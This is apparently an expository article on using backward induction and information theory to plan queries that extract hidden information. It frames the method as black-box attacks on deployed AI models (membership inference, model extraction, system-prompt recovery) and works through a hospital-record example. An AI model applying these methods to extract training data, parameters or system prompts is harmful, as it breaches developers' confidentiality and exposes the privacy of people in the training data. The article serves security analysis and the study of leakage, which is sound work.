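# Planning queries by backward induction to extract hidden information from AI models

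## What a deployed model hides and how questions reveal it

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the organisation that built it can use, usually by sending it inputs over the internet and getting outputs back. The outputs depend on several things these users do not see. Developers trained the model on a large collection of records, some of them private. Training set the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. In many products, the developer also places written instructions, called the system prompt, before whatever the user types. Because all of these shape the output, each output may contain some information about them, and someone who chooses inputs carefully can sometimes infer what is hidden.

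Choosing which inputs to give a model is a planning problem, and small cases can be solved exactly. Given the possible secrets, the possible questions and the probability of every answer, a computer can find the best plan of questioning by backward induction, a method that settles the last decision first and works back to the first. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) shows how to do this for secrets in general. The paper belongs to quantitative information flow, the part of computer security that measures how much a system's visible behaviour reveals about its confidential data. Its examples are a hospital database and a cryptographic device, but questioning an AI model has the same structure, with a fixed secret, a set of permitted questions, and answers that depend on the secret and the question.

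### Black-box access and three attacks

A *query* is one input sent to the model, and an *answer* is whatever the model returns that the questioner can observe. *Black-box access* is the ability to send queries and see answers without seeing the model's parameters or internal states. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an official vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this ability "query access" and reserve "black-box" for attacks by someone with minimal or no knowledge of the system. In white-box attacks, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface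 that ordinary users already have.

How much a questioner can learn from one answer depends on that interface. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, may return only a label, or it may add a number for its confidence. A language model may return only text, or it may also report the probabilities it assigned to pieces of that text, and some services let the user adjust how random the output is. A label from a two-way classifier has only two possible values, so it can sort the possible secrets into at most two groups, while a confidence score with several decimal places could in principle sort them into thousands.

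*Membership inference* is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer alone can be damaging. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data reveals the diagnosis.

*Model extraction* is an attempt to learn a model's architecture or parameters by querying it. Companies that sell access to a model usually want to keep both confidential. An attacker may also use the parameters to carry out further attacks that are not possible with black-box access.

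*System-prompt recovery*, which the NIST taxonomy calls prompt extraction, is an attempt to make a language model reveal the instructions its developer placed before the user's input, or other text in its context that users do not normally see. Developers may treat these instructions as commercial secrets, and some of the instructions are relevant to security.

NIST classes all of these under "privacy", although only membership inference concerns personal data in the everyday sense. The traditional computer security term is "confidentiality", but researchers who study attacks on machine learning have tended to use "privacy" for both. Cryptography applied during training can keep the training data secret from the people and machines doing the training, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that the finished model may still leak that data to those who interact with it.

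### Belief, entropy and information gain

Planning queries requires a way to describe how much the questioner knows. The usual way is to treat the secret as a random variable, X, whose randomness represents the questioner's ignorance. The secret itself is fixed, since a system prompt is a fixed piece of text and a record either was in the training data or was not. Before the first query, the questioner assigns a probability to each possible secret. These probabilities are the *prior*, and the probabilities the questioner assigns at any later moment are the questioner's *belief*.

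In Boreale and Pampaloni's framework, a set of tables describes the model, with one table for each query a. Each table has a row for every possible secret x and a column for every possible answer y. The entry p(y | x, a) is the probability of answer y to query a if the secret is x. When every entry is 0 or 1, the secret and the query together determine the answer. Other values allow for noise, whether accidental or added by the system's designer.

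After an answer arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new p(x) = p(y | x, a) · p(x) ÷ Σ p(y | x′, a) · p(x′)

The sum in the divisor runs over all possible secrets x′. The questioner multiplies the old probability of each secret by the probability that the secret would have produced the observed answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This raises the probability of secrets that made the answer likely and reduces to zero the probability of any that made it impossible.

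Suppose the secret is a whole number from 1 to 8, all equally likely, and the answers are truthful. The questioner asks whether the number is above 4. A "yes" rules out 1, 2, 3 and 4 and raises the probability of each remaining number from 1/8 to 1/4. Asking next whether it is above 6 leaves two candidates, and a third question leaves one.

How much uncertainty was there to begin with? Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured it with a logarithm. When all the possibilities are equally likely, the measure is the logarithm of their number, and with base 2 the unit is the bit, a word he credited to J. W. Tukey. A device with two stable positions stores one bit, and N such devices store N bits, because together they have 2 to the power N states. Eight equally likely secrets therefore amount to 3 bits. For probabilities that are not all equal, the measure becomes *Shannon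 entropy*:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

It is largest when all the secrets are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. In the example, it falls from 3 bits to 2, then 1, then 0.

The *information gain* of a query is the amount by which the questioner should expect it to reduce entropy. It equals the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. Each halving question gains exactly 1 bit, but a lopsided question gains less. If the questioner first asks whether the number is 1, a "yes" has probability 1/8 and ends the search, while a "no" has probability 7/8 and leaves seven candidates, or 2.81 bits. The average remaining entropy is 2.46 bits, so the question gains only 0.54 bits. No yes/no question can gain more than 1 bit, and with truthful answers a question gains the full bit only when "yes" and "no" are equally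 likely.

Noise reduces the information gained from a query. Suppose each answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong, independently of the others. After a "yes" to "above 4?", the numbers 5 to 8 each have probability 0.225 and the numbers 1 to 4 each have 0.025. The entropy is now 2.47 bits, so the query gained 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if answers were always truthful. The questioner could then repeat the question as a check, for an expected gain of about 0.21 bits. Asking whether the number is even would have an expected gain of 0.53 bits, because it splits both 1 to 4 and 5 to 8 in half.

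Repeating the question also shows why the definition uses the *expected* fall in entropy. If the second answer is "no", it cancels the first, so each of the eight numbers again has probability 1/8 and the entropy rises back to 3 bits. A single answer can therefore leave the questioner less certain than before, but on average over the possible answers, a query never raises the entropy. Boreale and Pampaloni prove this for a family of uncertainty measures that includes Shannon entropy.

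The choice of measure affects how useful each question appears. Another member of that family is the probability that the questioner's best single guess would be wrong. With eight equally likely numbers and truthful answers, three halving questions reduce this probability from 7/8 to 3/4, then 1/2, then 0. Shannon entropy falls by one bit with each question, but the probability of a wrong guess falls four times as much with the last question as with the first. Someone who needs the exact secret and has no use for a shortlist may care more about this probability. Entropy in bits is still the usual measure, and "information gain" below means a fall in Shannon entropy unless the text says otherwise.

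Measured in bits, the three attacks target secrets of very different sizes. Whether a record was in the training data is a yes/no question, so the answer holds at most 1 bit. A system prompt of a few hundred words holds far more, though much less than its length suggests, because most strings of words make no sense as instructions. A billion parameters stored at 16 bits each could hold up to 16 billion bits.

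### Questioning as a Markov decision process

A questioner with several queries to spend faces a chain of decisions, each of which affects the position from which the next one starts. The standard mathematical description of such a chain is the Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four ingredients:

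- a set of states in which the world can be;
- a set of actions open to the decision-maker;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of arriving in each state after taking a given action in a given state;
- a reward function, which gives the expected immediate payoff of each action in each state.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward can depend only on the present state and action, so a decision-maker who knows the present state gains nothing by remembering how it came about. A finite-horizon problem also specifies a number of steps, the *horizon*, and the aim is to maximize the expected total reward over those steps. The solution is a rule that names an action for every state and every number of steps remaining, because an action that is good on the last step can be a poor choice on the first.

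The definition requires that the decision-maker can see the state. Here the obvious candidate for the state is the secret, which the questioner cannot see. The questioner cannot follow a rule such as "if the secret is 6, ask this" because they don't yet know whether the secret is 6.

Robots present the same difficulty. Kaelbling and colleagues describe one that moves through an office building with unreliable wheels and sensors and is never sure which corridor it is in. The solution is to treat the robot's whole belief, the full list of probabilities, as the state. Its most probable location is not enough to act on, because a lost robot should perhaps stop and read a sign, whereas one that is nearly certain should carry on. The decision-maker always has access to its own belief, which, if calculated correctly, contains all the information from past actions and observations about where the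 robot is now. The Markov restriction therefore holds for beliefs, even though it fails for raw observations.

A secret doesn't change while the questioner asks about it, so a belief about it is easier to update than a robot's belief about its position. The robot's update has to account for both what it has just observed and where its last action may have taken it. Without the movement step, the update is just Bayes' rule as given above. Boreale and Pampaloni build their decision process this way, with a belief at every point where the questioner must choose. The table shows how the pieces correspond.

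| Part of the process | When planning queries | In the eight-number example, after one "yes" to "above 4?" |
|---|---|---|
| State | The current belief | 5, 6, 7 and 8, with probability 1/4 each |
| Action | The next query | "Is it above 6?" |
| Transition probabilities | The probability of each answer, and so of each new belief | 1/2 for {7, 8}, 1/2 for {5, 6} |
| Reward | The information gain of the query | 1 bit |
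| Horizon | The number of queries allowed | 3 in all, 2 remaining |

A *strategy* here is a rule that gives the next query for every sequence of past answers. There are infinitely many possible beliefs about eight numbers, but a questioner who starts from a given prior and has finitely many possible queries and answers can reach only finitely many of them within the horizon. With the three halving questions, the questioner can reach 15 beliefs: the prior, two after the first answer, four after the second and eight after the third.

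Using the belief as the state also saves computation, because different histories can lead to the same belief. In the noisy example, a "yes" and then a "no" to the same question return the questioner to the prior, so the best next query is the same as for someone starting from the prior with that many queries left. This requires the answers to be independent of one another once the secret is fixed. Boreale and Pampaloni ensure this by assuming that the system keeps no memory between queries. A chatbot meets the condition only if every query starts a new conversation, because earlier exchanges in a conversation are part of the input.

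A larger difficulty is that the questioner may not know enough to plan the questions. Boreale and Pampaloni assume an adversary who has the prior and the complete tables of answer probabilities, but the black-box attacker in the NIST taxonomy may know almost nothing about the system except how to send it an input. Filling in the tables for a commercial language model would require knowing a great deal about how it responds under each possible secret, and it is not obvious where an outsider would get that knowledge. This leaves open whether a questioner can compute the best questions in advance, for how large a problem, and whether that computation describes what people did when they extracted training records, parameters or system prompts from real models through black-box access.

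## Computing the best sequence of queries by backward induction

A questioner who has the prior and the complete tables of answer probabilities can compute the best queries exactly by working backward from the last one. They first find the query with the largest expected gain for each belief they might hold with one query left. That gain is the value of holding that belief, and they use these values to choose the best query when two are left, and so on back to the first query.

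### Earlier versions of the problem

Statisticians studied this problem before computer scientists did. *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (DeGroot, 1962) considers an experimenter who wants to learn the value of a parameter. The information in an experiment is again the expected reduction in uncertainty, but the measure of uncertainty need not be Shannon entropy. The experimenter chooses experiments one after another, either to minimize the expected uncertainty after a fixed number of experiments or to reach a set level of uncertainty with the fewest experiments on average. The fixed-number version is the problem of a questioner with a query budget, where the parameter is the secret and the experiments are queries.

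Security researchers came to query planning by studying cryptographic hardware. Köpf and Basin (2007), in *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks*, studied devices that hold a secret key. An attacker who sends such a device a message can measure its response time or power use. These by-products, called side channels, depend partly on the key. Köpf and Basin assumed that a given key and message always produce the same measurement, so each message divides the possible keys into groups according to the measurement they produce. Sending the message reveals which group contains the real key, and the attacker can then consider only that group when choosing the next message.

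An attacker wants to identify which of four possible keys, numbered 1 to 4, is correct, and can choose from three messages. The first separates key 1 from the rest, the second separates keys 1 and 2 from keys 3 and 4, and the third separates key 4 from the rest. Starting with the second message always identifies the key in two steps, because the first message can then separate 1 from 2, or the third can separate 3 from 4. Starting with the first message usually leaves three keys, and no single message can separate all three.

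Backward induction helps little against some systems. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021) applies the same description to a password checker that accepts or rejects each guess. Each guess tests only one password, so if all passwords are equally likely, the attacker can do no better than to try a new one each time.

Köpf and Basin also tried their method on simulated arithmetic circuits with 2- to 8-bit inputs, using an approximation to the best attack. The integer multiplier's running time revealed how many 1s the key contained. With the more complicated finite-field circuits, one timing measurement revealed more than that, and a second could reveal everything that remained. In a later journal version, Köpf and Basin (2011) measured the leakage of a security protocol in the same way, so the approach does not depend on physical measurements.

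### The model

Boreale and Pampaloni extended this work to noisy answers, arbitrary priors and a wide choice of uncertainty measures. They learned only after publishing a first version, from a colleague in statistics, how close DeGroot had come to the same model. Their model has finite sets of secrets, queries and answers, a prior p, the answer tables, and an uncertainty measure U, which maps a belief to a number.

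U has to satisfy two conditions. It must be continuous, so that a tiny change in belief never makes the uncertainty jump, and it must be concave. Concavity has an intuitive meaning. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two procedures will generate the secret. A questioner who does not see the coin should be at least as uncertain, on average, as one who does. In symbols,

U(λp + (1 − λ)q) ≥ λU(p) + (1 − λ)U(q)

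where p and q are the beliefs appropriate to the two procedures and λ is the probability that the coin selects p. The same inequality explains why no query has a negative expected gain. Before an answer arrives, the questioner's belief is the weighted average of the beliefs that the possible answers would produce, so its uncertainty is at least as large as their average uncertainty.

Shannon entropy meets both conditions, and so does the probability that the best single guess is wrong. So does *guessing entropy*, the average number of guesses needed to find the secret when the questioner tries candidates from most to least probable. Variance also meets them when the secret is a number. Security researchers widely use min-entropy, the negative logarithm of the largest probability, but it does not meet both conditions because it is neither concave nor convex.

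A strategy can be drawn as a *strategy tree*, with a query at each node and an answer on each branch. It contains no probabilities, so the questioner can follow it without using Bayes' rule. The *tree of beliefs*, which Boreale and Pampaloni call an attack tree, has the questioner's current belief at each node and an answer with its probability on each branch. It also has an extra layer at the bottom for the beliefs that follow the final answers. Drawing it requires the prior and the answer tables as well as the strategy, so the same strategy tree produces a different tree of beliefs for a questioner with a different prior.

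A strategy's gain is the uncertainty of the prior minus the average uncertainty at the leaves, or bottom nodes, of the tree of beliefs. The average weights each leaf by the probability of reaching it, which is the product of the probabilities along the branches leading to that leaf.

### Splitting the gain into a first step and a remainder

Comparing every complete strategy in this way would work, but it would repeat a great deal of arithmetic, since many strategies share the same later stages. The recursion avoids the repetition. It needs three pieces of notation:

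- pₐ(y) is the probability that a questioner with belief p will see answer y to query a. It equals Σ p(x) · p(y | x, a), summed over the secrets x, which is also the divisor in Bayes' rule.
- pᵃʸ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after query a and answer y.
- Iₐ(p) is the gain from asking a and then stopping, which is U(p) − Σ pₐ(y) · U(pᵃʸ), summed over the answers y.

Take any strategy that begins with query a. Its total gain is the uncertainty at the start minus the average uncertainty at the end. Now subtract the average uncertainty just after the first answer and add it back, which leaves the total unchanged:

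total gain = [uncertainty at the start − average after the first answer] + [average after the first answer − average at the end]

The first bracket is Iₐ(p). The second is the average gain from the rest of the strategy, taken over the possible first answers y with weights pₐ(y). After seeing y, the questioner holds the belief pᵃʸ, and the rest of the strategy is itself a strategy, one query shorter. Its gain is the expected fall in uncertainty from pᵃʸ onwards.

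This holds for good and bad strategies alike. To get the best one, note that the questioner can continue differently after different answers. What they plan to do after a "yes" places no restriction on what they plan to do after a "no", so they can pick the best continuation for each answer separately. Writing Vₗ(p) for the largest expected gain available to a questioner with belief p and l queries left, Boreale and Pampaloni obtain

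Vₗ(p) = maxₐ [ Iₐ(p) + Σ pₐ(y) · Vₗ₋₁(pᵃʸ) ]

with V₀(p) = 0, because a questioner with no queries left can gain nothing more. The maximum runs over all the permitted queries, and the sum runs over the answers that have a positive probability. Mathematicians call an equation of this form a Bellman equation. A query can win on either term. One that teaches the questioner almost nothing may still be the best opening if it makes the next query much more valuable, as when an envelope contains only a note saying which other envelope holds the secret.

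The intermediate uncertainties cancel when the gains from each query are added up, so the questioner could find the same strategy by minimising only the average uncertainty at the end. The advantage of counting the gain step by step is that it gives each query its own reward, as the standard form of a Markov decision process requires.

### From the leaves to the root

To turn the recursion into a procedure, draw every possible tree of beliefs at once. The root is the prior. One branch leads from it to each permitted query, and from each query one branch leads to the belief that follows each possible answer. Beliefs and queries alternate in this way down to the beliefs that the questioner could hold after the last answer. The calculation then goes upwards:

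1. Give every belief at the bottom the value 0.
2. Move up to the queries just above. The value of a query is its immediate gain plus the average value of the beliefs below it, weighted by the probabilities of the answers.
3. Move up to the beliefs above those queries. The value of a belief is the highest value among its queries. Mark the query that achieves it, choosing either one if there is a tie.
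4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the root has a value.

The value at the root is the largest expected gain that any strategy with that many queries can achieve. Following the marked queries down from the root gives a strategy that achieves it. The questioner does all of this computation before sending the first query, and then only has to look up the next query after each answer.

### Ten hospital records and two queries

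Boreale and Pampaloni illustrate the model with a fragment of a hospital database. An attacker has a copy of the ten records below, without names, and knows that John Doe is one of the patients. The attacker wants to find his record to learn his disease. A truthful source, perhaps the hospital's own database, will answer questions about his ZIP code, age or date of discharge, but allows only two questions about any one person.

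| Record | ZIP code | Age | Discharge date | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z1 | 65 | d2 | Heart disease |
| 2 | z1 | 65 | d2 | Flu |
| 3 | z1 | 67 | d2 | Short breath |
| 4 | z1 | 68 | d1 | Obesity |
| 5 | z1 | 68 | d1 | Heart disease |
| 6 | z3 | 66 | d2 | Heart disease |
| 7 | z3 | 67 | d2 | Obesity |
| 8 | z3 | 31 | d2 | Short breath |
| 9 | z2 | 30 | d3 | Heart disease |
| 10 | z2 | 31 | d3 | Obesity |

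The secret is the record number. All ten records are equally likely at first, so the attacker starts with log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, of uncertainty. Learning only the age gives the attacker 2.52 bits, only the ZIP code 1.49, and only the discharge date 1.37.

Backward induction begins with the second query. Suppose the attacker has already asked for the age:

- An answer of 66 or 30 leaves a single record, so a further query is worth nothing.
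- An answer of 65 leaves records 1 and 2, and 68 leaves records 4 and 5. Each of these pairs agrees on ZIP code and discharge date as well, so a further query is again worth nothing.
- An answer of 67 leaves records 3 and 7. They have the same discharge date but different ZIP codes, so asking for the ZIP code gains 1 bit.
- An answer of 31 leaves records 8 and 10, which differ in both respects, so either remaining question gains 1 bit.

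The answers 67 and 31 each have probability 2/10, so the second query is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 bits on average. Asking for age first therefore has a total value of 2.52 + 0.40 = 2.92 bits.

The other openings require the same calculation. If the attacker starts with the ZIP code, age is the best follow-up whatever the answer. Asking for age gains 1.52 bits when the code is z1, 1 when it is z2 and 1.58 when it is z3, for an average of 1.44. The total is again 2.92 bits because the attacker has collected the same two facts in the opposite order. Opening with the discharge date yields at most 2.72 bits. The root therefore has a value of 2.92 bits, which the attacker can achieve by asking for age and then ZIP code.

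Planning makes a noticeable difference even in a problem this small. Boreale and Pampaloni also draw a two-query strategy as an illustration, without trying to make it good. It gains 2.45 bits from the same source with the same budget.

More queries would not raise the attacker's expected gain above 2.92 bits. Records 1 and 2 give identical answers to all three questions, and so do records 4 and 5. The attacker has a 4/10 chance of ending with one of these pairs, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.4 bits, and subtracting it from the initial 3.32 bits gives 2.92. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that the maximum gain over strategies of any length depends only on the prior and on which secrets the queries can tell apart. Here the queries distinguish eight groups of records. A prior that made the eight groups equally likely would let the attacker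 gain 3 bits, the most possible under any prior.

The 2.92 bits are an average. Six times out of ten, the attacker identifies the record and gains the full 3.32 bits. The other four times, the attacker gains 2.32 bits and narrows the record down to two patients with different diseases.

### The same problem with noisy ages

In a second version of the example, the source protects patients by adding −1, 0 or +1 to the true age, each with probability 1/3. A reported age of 66 could now belong to anyone aged 65, 66 or 67, so records 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 remain possible matches. The answers for ZIP code and discharge date are still exact.

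The next table compares the possible first queries. Each cell adds two numbers: the immediate gain in bits and the average value of the best second query. Some totals seem to be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| First query | Exact ages | Noisy ages |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.52 + 0.40 = 2.92 | 1.61 + 0.80 = 2.40 |
| ZIP code | 1.49 + 1.44 = 2.92 | 1.49 + 0.89 = 2.38 |
| Discharge date | 1.37 + 1.35 = 2.72 | 1.37 + 0.78 = 2.15 |

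Age is still the best first query, but it beats ZIP code by only about 0.02 bits. The appendix to Boreale and Pampaloni's paper makes the gap look larger because it gives values of 2.11 and 2.27 bits for the other two first queries. Those values appear to be arithmetic errors, since the ten records give 2.38 and 2.15. The paper's best strategy and its value of about 2.4 bits are correct.

With noisy ages, the best second query depends on the first answer. If the source reports 66, the five remaining patients all left hospital on the same date, so asking for the date gains nothing. Asking for the ZIP code gains 0.97 bits. If the source reports 68, records 3, 4, 5 and 7 remain. Asking for the date splits them evenly and gains 1 bit, compared with 0.81 bits for the ZIP code.

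The noise reduces what the best two-query attacker learns by about half a bit, but it doesn't protect against an attacker with unlimited queries. In the model, the source draws a new random offset each time, so such an attacker could repeat the age question until the errors averaged out. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that repeating every query indefinitely reaches the same maximum as the best adaptive strategy, which in this example is again 2.92 bits. Lasting protection therefore also requires a limit on the number of queries.

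### How the measure of uncertainty changes the best query

So far the attacker has wanted to know the record number, and gains have been measured in bits. If the attacker has a different aim, the same recursion can give a different query. Suppose the source refuses to give ages and allows only one question. Which question should the attacker ask?

| What the attacker wants | Asking for the ZIP code | Asking for the discharge date |
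|---|---|---|
| Least entropy about the record | gains 1.49 bits | gains 1.37 bits |
| Least entropy about the disease | gains 0.21 bits | gains 0.30 bits |
| Best chance of guessing the record in one try | rises from 1/10 to 3/10 | rises from 1/10 to 3/10 |
| Best chance of guessing the disease in one try | stays at 4/10 | stays at 4/10 |

ZIP code is better for narrowing down the record, and discharge date is better for narrowing down the disease. But an attacker with only one guess at the record does equally well with either question, because both sort the ten records into three groups. If the attacker has one guess at the disease instead, neither question helps, and the attacker can simply guess heart disease, the most common of the four.

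The measure also affects plans of more than one step. In the noisy problem with two queries, opening with age was slightly better than opening with ZIP code when the attacker measured gain in bits. If all that matters is one final guess at the record, the two openings are equally good, and each allows a correct guess 17 times in 30.

Entropy and the chance of a correct guess can rank two queries in opposite orders. For example, one query might split ten equally likely records into two groups of five, while another puts two records in groups of their own and leaves the other eight together. The even split gains more information, 1 bit compared with 0.92. But the uneven split gives a 3/10 chance of guessing correctly, compared with 2/10, because it produces three groups instead of two.

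DeGroot advised choosing the measure according to how the experimenter will use the knowledge. If the later decisions and their losses are known, they determine the measure. Boreale and Pampaloni make this connection precise with a forecaster who must state a probability for every possible secret and then receives a penalty that depends on the truth. If honest forecasts minimize the expected penalty, that minimum is a concave function of the forecaster's belief and so can serve as a measure of uncertainty. Shannon entropy corresponds to a penalty of −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the true secret. The probability of a wrong guess corresponds to a penalty of 1 if the forecaster's best guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. Conversely, under a mild extra condition, every concave measure of uncertainty corresponds to such a penalty, so choosing a measure amounts to deciding how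 heavily to penalize each kind of mistake.

QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains when one query is at least as good as another for every prior and every concave measure. This holds exactly when someone with the first query's answer could imitate the second's by adding randomness, a result David Blackwell established in the 1950s. For example, anyone who knows an exact age can add the random offset that produces a noisy one, so no attacker, whatever their aim, should prefer the noisy age.

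Neither ZIP code nor discharge date passes the test against the other. Of the two, only the date separates records 4 and 5 from records 1, 2 and 3, and only the ZIP code separates records 6, 7 and 8 from records 1, 2 and 3. Even an exact age is not the best query for every purpose. It doesn't distinguish record 3 from record 7, whose patients live in different places, so an attacker who cares only about where John Doe lives should ask for his ZIP code.

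A claim that a sequence of queries is "optimal" is therefore incomplete without the measure used. Someone trying to reconstruct an AI model's entire system prompt may need a different measure from someone who only wants to know whether the prompt mentions a particular customer.

### The five planning assumptions

The recursion is exact for a questioner who, like the hospital attacker, satisfies five assumptions. Each assumption corresponds to a specific part of the formula.

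1. **The questioner knows a finite set of possible secrets and has a prior over them.** This supplies p, the belief at the root. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the secrets on the list, so if the true secret is missing, no sequence of answers will ever lead to it. The hospital attacker has ten records to consider. For a system prompt, the list would have to include every text that the developer might have written.

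2. **The questioner knows the probability of every answer to every query under every secret.** These probabilities determine pₐ(y) and pᵃʸ, and through them both the immediate gain and the value of what follows. The hospital attacker can fill in the tables because they hold a copy of the records, and Köpf and Basin likewise assume an attacker with full knowledge of how the device works. With wrong tables the procedure would still produce a strategy and a value, but they would be correct only for some other system.

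3. **Once the secret is fixed, the answers are independent of one another.** This allows the last term to be Vₗ₋₁(pᵃʸ), which depends on the past only through the current belief, and it allows the questioner to use the same tables at every step. If the hospital chose one random offset for each patient and reused it, asking for the age a second time would reveal nothing new, but the recursion would still credit the repeated question with a gain. Planning is sometimes possible without this assumption. Boreale and Pampaloni mention work by Mardziel and colleagues, who also used backward induction, on systems with memory and secrets that change over time.

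4. **There are few enough queries to list.** The maximum over a requires the questioner to evaluate every permitted query at every belief they might reach. The hospital allows three kinds of question. A language model accepts almost any text up to its length limit.

5. **The defender does not react.** The formula contains a maximum for the questioner's choices and an average over the answers, with no term for the choices of an opponent. Boreale and Pampaloni describe their adversary as playing against Nature. For the same reason, the questioner has no need to choose queries at random, as a poker player might, because nobody is trying to predict them. A defender who noticed a suspicious series of queries and began to give vaguer answers, or closed the account, would be a second player, and the questioner's best plan would then depend on how that player was likely to respond.

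## What is gained by adapting and by looking ahead

A strategy found by backward induction adapts, because each query can depend on the answers so far, and looks ahead, because each query is planned with later ones in mind. Simpler strategies can have one of these advantages without the other. A questioner who uses a fixed list of queries can plan the whole list in advance but cannot change it in response to the answers. A *greedy* questioner adapts to every answer but always asks the query with the largest immediate information gain, without considering later queries.

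### Adapting to earlier answers

Boreale and Pampaloni use an example to show how much adapting can matter. Someone writes a secret bit on paper and puts it in one of N numbered envelopes, chosen at random. Every other envelope contains a note giving the number of the envelope with the bit. An adaptive questioner opens any envelope and, if it holds a note, opens the envelope the note names. The questioner therefore finds the bit in at most two queries, however large N is.

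A questioner with a fixed list cannot act on the note and must keep opening envelopes in the planned order. Boreale and Pampaloni give the length of the list as N − 1, but guaranteeing success takes N queries, because if the bit is in the last envelope, the questioner will know where it is after N − 1 queries but won't have read it. With 100 envelopes and only two queries, a fixed list finds the bit 2% of the time.

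The size of the gap depends on which queries the system permits. Suppose again that the secret is a number from 1 to 8, and that the only permitted questions have the form "is it above k?". An adaptive questioner needs three of them. A fixed list needs all seven, because only "above 3?" separates 3 from 4, and likewise for every other pair of neighbours. But if the questioner may also ask whether the number is even and whether it is one of 3, 4, 7 and 8, adapting gains nothing, because those two questions and "above 4?" identify the number in any order.

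Boreale and Pampaloni prove that if an adaptive strategy has length l and uses h distinct queries, some fixed list of h × l queries gains at least as much information. The list contains each of the h queries l times. No path through the adaptive strategy contains more than l queries, so the list covers every path. The order of the queries doesn't matter, because the answers are independent once the secret is fixed, and Bayes' rule gives the same final belief in any order. Someone with all the answers could therefore replay the adaptive strategy by looking up each answer when the strategy calls for it, and the leftover answers cannot lower the expected gain.

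When answers contain no noise, repeating a query is pointless, so the fixed list needs at most h queries. The envelope example needs exactly h, because the two-step strategy might open any of the N envelopes, depending on the note, and the fixed list has to include them all.

The hospital source answers only three kinds of question, so a fixed list of queries cannot do much worse than an adaptive strategy. With exact ages, the best two-query strategy is a fixed list, age and then ZIP code. With noisy ages, the same list gains 2.38 bits, compared with 2.40 for the best adaptive strategy.

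Boreale and Pampaloni conclude that for a system with a moderate number of queries, a security analyst can study fixed lists alone, which are easier to analyse. But the theorem compares a short adaptive strategy with a longer list, and a questioner who can make only a few queries may not be able to finish that list. The factor h can also be enormous for a system such as a language model.

### Why the difference disappears with unlimited queries

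Two secrets are *indistinguishable* if every query has the same answer probabilities under both. No strategy can tell them apart, because each answer multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same as in the prior. If records 1 and 2 are indistinguishable and the hospital attacker starts out thinking record 1 is three times as likely as record 2, it will still be three times as likely after a thousand questions. An attacker can learn at most which group of indistinguishable secrets contains the true one.

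A fixed list of queries can also reveal the secret's group if every query is repeated often enough. Secrets in different groups have different answer probabilities for at least one query, so the answer frequencies eventually identify the group. An adaptive questioner may find the group much sooner, but it can't narrow down the secret any further.

Boreale and Pampaloni show that, with K groups, the questioner can gain at most log₂ K bits and can raise the chance of guessing correctly in one try by at most 1 − 1/K. The hospital's maximum of 3 bits under any prior is an example of the first limit.

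### Looking ahead

Suppose a system holds two independent random bits, and the questioner wants to know only their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Query A returns one bit and query B returns the other. Query C returns the exclusive-or, but each answer independently has a 0.4 probability of being wrong. The questioner can make two queries.

A greedy questioner picks the question with the largest immediate gain. Knowing one bit gives no information about whether the other matches it, so A and B each provide 0 bits. C provides 0.03 bits, so the questioner asks C. Whatever the answer, A and B would still provide nothing on their own, so the questioner asks C again and finishes with about 0.06 bits.

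Backward induction starts from the last query. If the questioner knows the answer to A, then B is worth 1 bit. Asking A first therefore has a total value of 1 bit, although its immediate gain is 0. The planner asks A, then B, and knows the exclusive-or for certain.

The greedy questioner keeps asking C however many questions it is allowed, because C always offers some small gain while A and B offer none. It would need about 130 answers to guess the exclusive-or with 99% reliability.

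The recursion applies here only if the secret is the pair of bits and uncertainty is measured only on their exclusive-or. If the secret were the exclusive-or itself, the answers to A and B would not be independent given the secret, because an exclusive-or of 0 means they are equal.

Looking two steps ahead is enough in this example, but harder problems are easy to construct. If the secret is the exclusive-or of ten bits, any nine of them reveal nothing about the secret, so a questioner who looks fewer than ten steps ahead sees no value in asking for any of them.

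The next table gives the expected gain in bits from two queries. Full planning cannot do worse than the other two methods, because it searches every strategy they could produce.

| Problem | Best fixed list | Greedy | Full planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit hidden in one of 100 envelopes | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Hospital, exact ages | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| Hospital, noisy ages | 2.38 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

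In the envelope example, nearly all the gain comes from adapting and none from looking ahead, because a greedy questioner who has read the note will follow it. In the exclusive-or example, looking ahead provides nearly all the gain and adapting provides none. Neither makes much difference in the hospital example.

### When greedy comes with a guarantee

The greedy questioner fails on the exclusive-or because A and B are valuable only in combination. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, define a condition that rules this out. Give the questioner a score that depends on the queries, the answers and possibly the secret. Let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected increase in the score from asking query e when ψ is the record of queries and answers so far. The score is *adaptive submodular* if

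Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ is a longer record that begins with everything in ψ. This is a form of diminishing returns: a query never becomes more valuable because the questioner has waited, whatever answers have arrived in the meantime.

A greedy questioner always chooses the query with the largest expected increase in the score. Golovin and Krause prove that if the score also is never expected to fall after a query, the greedy questioner achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected score of the best adaptive strategy with the same number of queries.

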